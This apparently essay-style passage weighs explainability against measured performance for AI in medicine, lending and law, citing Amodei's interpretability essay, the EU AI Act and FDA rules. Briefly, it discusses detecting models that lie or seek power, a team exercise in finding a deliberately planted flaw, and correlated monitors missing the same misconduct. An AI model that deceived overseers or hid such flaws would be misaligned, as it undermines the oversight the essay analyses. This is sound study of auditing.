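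In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei is more concerned with deception. He compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but isn't reliable. He hopes for an MRI-like scan of a model's internals that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected such a scan to be possible within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

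As evidence of progress, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That's encouraging, but those teams had been told to work out what was wrong, whereas a developer checking a new model doesn't know whether anything is. The exercise therefore doesn't answer Neel Nanda's objection that tools with large gaps can't show a model is free of deception.

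TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports a related worry that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West raised in *Science* in June 2026. They are concerned about agents that stay active for long periods and learn about their users' fears and social needs, while people understand the agents less and less. They want researchers to encourage agents to communicate in ways that humans can follow. If an agent keeps changing as it learns about its user, earlier test results also become a less reliable guide to what it will do now.

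### Do machines deserve a stricter standard?

Human experts could not meet many of these demands. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it's a double standard to expect more transparency from machines than from people. When a judge explains a ruling, people accept reasons expressed as beliefs and goals, as in Dennett's intentional stance, without asking for an account of the judge's neurons. Zerilli and his colleagues think machine decisions should be explained in the same way. According to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton has made a similar comparison, noting that people and neural networks can both read a handwritten number without being able to say how.

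Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations justify a stricter standard for algorithms than for people, including some in automated transport. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* takes a position in between, noting that medicine has dealt with opaque human brains for millennia, but that a patient can at least ask a doctor about a decision.

The experiments on choice blindness suggest that the doctor's answers may be less informative than they sound, so Zerilli's team is right that human reasons are often poor evidence of what caused a decision. But the same performance can justify more trust in a person than in a machine, because people already know a great deal about other people. An examiner can assume that a medical student who passes would notice an upside-down scan, but can't assume this about a model with the same exam score. This advantage has limits, since people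 also misjudge which related tasks a human expert can do.

Human experts are also answerable for their mistakes. A careless surgeon can lose the right to practise, while an AI surgeon can't be meaningfully punished, although its manufacturer can. When a doctor works with an opaque model, liability can even weaken the human check by making the doctor reluctant to overrule the model. *Explainability matters* (2025) considers a doctor who gets a diagnosis without reasons from a system it calls an "Oracle". If the doctor follows the system and it's right, there is no liability. If it's wrong, the doctor may share the blame with the manufacturer or avoid it entirely. A doctor who wrongly overrules the system bears the blame alone.

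Doctors would therefore have a reason to agree with the Oracle even if it weren't very accurate. This conclusion comes from analyzing incentives, not from studying real doctors, and it depends on how courts assign blame. But if doctors do respond this way, a hospital can't count their agreement as independent evidence that the Oracle is right.

### One model and a thousand doctors

Machines also differ from people in how their errors combine. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have one patient with a rare sign of disease, and a different doctor sees each patient. Each doctor has an independent 1% chance of not knowing the sign. If all the hospitals instead use the same model, there is a 1% chance that it hasn't learned the sign and misses every case.

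The expected number of missed patients is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 either way. With the doctors, the actual number will usually be close to 10 and will exceed 20 less than 0.2% of the time. With the model, there's a 99% chance that nobody is missed and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

Real doctors aren't fully independent, because they read the same textbooks. If n is the number of patients, p the chance of missing each one, and ρ the correlation between any two misses, the standard deviation of the total is

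√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

This is about 3 patients when ρ = 0 and about 99 when ρ = 1, as for the single model. Even a correlation of 0.05 raises it to about 22. Human errors can also be highly correlated, as when surgeons throughout the profession removed too much tissue for the same mistaken reason.

Second opinions are also less useful when errors are correlated, just as a second monitor is less useful if it misses the same misconduct as the first. Asking another copy of the same model adds nothing. But once someone discovers the model's mistake, a single update may fix it in every hospital, whereas each doctor who doesn't know the sign has to learn it.

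A health service that cares only about average performance should treat the model and the doctors as equal. One that especially wants to avoid a disaster has good reason to prefer the doctors, or to use several models that fail in different ways. It can use several models without an explanation of any of them if it has evidence that their failures differ.

### What people want an explanation for

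People disagree partly because they want explanations for different purposes. If a patient wants to know their chances with an AI surgeon, its results with similar patients are the obvious evidence, and an account of how it chooses each cut might tell them very little. Those results are less useful for predicting how the surgeon will handle a tumour unlike any it has treated. An explanation could help there if it correctly describes what the surgeon responds to.

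Engineers who want to repair a system need more than performance results. They can see from the results that it fails, and sorting the failures may reveal a pattern, but they still have to find out what to change. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* lists this difficulty among its objections to opaque models. With Rudin's three rules, an engineer can change an age limit and know exactly which people the change affects. With a neural network, engineers can retrain the whole system and test it again, which may fix the problem without showing them why. Engineers still need to test performance after either kind of repair, because a change that looks right may be wrong.

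Someone who wants to contest a decision usually wants to know the reasons for it, not how accurate the system is on average. If a bank refuses a loan because its records wrongly show a missed payment, the applicant needs to know that the missed payment counted against them. *Beyond the Black Box* gives the example of a neurosurgeon who advises against operating on an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. The surgeon can cite the patient's age, the risk that the aneurysm will burst and the risk of surgery. The patient and family can challenge those reasons.

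The reasons also matter when doctors want to stop treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that disputes often arise because families don't know whether doctors want to stop because the treatment can't work or because the hospital is rationing it. Families couldn't learn which from a forecast of death, even a very accurate one. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that doctors will have at least a provisional duty to follow AI systems that become more accurate than they are. If those systems are opaque, doctors who follow them could have much less to tell their patients.

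A justification can help even if it doesn't accurately describe what happened inside the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations produced afterwards can help doctors justify decisions they made with AI. A patient can check whether the stated facts are true and whether they support the treatment. But if the patient suspects that the real reason was their race, a respectable justification could hide it. A regulator who can run the model could test for this by changing only the patient's recorded race and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If the model infers race from an address, though, the regulator has to think of changing the address too.

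People can learn from results alone, up to a point. Andrulis and colleagues quote a professional player of the video game Dota 2, who said after losing to OpenAI's program that players now pretty much copied its style. Players can copy the style by watching, but to know when it stops working, they need some idea of why it works, which they can get from an explanation or by experimenting.

### What the law asks for

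The EU AI Act requires both performance and some explanation from systems it classes as high-risk, though it doesn't ban opaque models. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

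These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they think harms their health, safety or rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but needn't trace the calculation through the network. The right covers most of the listed uses, but not AI that is high-risk only because it's part of a regulated product. A rejected loan applicant could therefore use it, but a patient of Hinton's AI surgeon probably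 couldn't. Because the right depends on the system being classed as high-risk, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

EU data protection law already gives people a similar right when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It said the company has to explain, in a form she can understand, how it used her data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

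American lenders also have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Amodei cites mortgages as an area where the legal requirement to explain decisions keeps lenders from using opaque models.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown if well-controlled studies show that its benefits outweigh its risks. For software that advises doctors, however, an explanation can determine whether the FDA regulates the product at all. Under a 2016 law, some of this software doesn't count as a medical device if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, even if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

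An opaque adviser will therefore usually count as a device, and its maker has to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. For many devices, that means showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often doesn't require a randomised trial. This can be much weaker evidence than the trials London had in mind. The FDA also lets makers seek advance approval for specified updates if they describe what will change and how they will test it. An autonomous surgeon would be new and high-risk, so its maker would almost certainly need clinical evidence before selling it, but wouldn't necessarily have to explain how the system chooses each cut.
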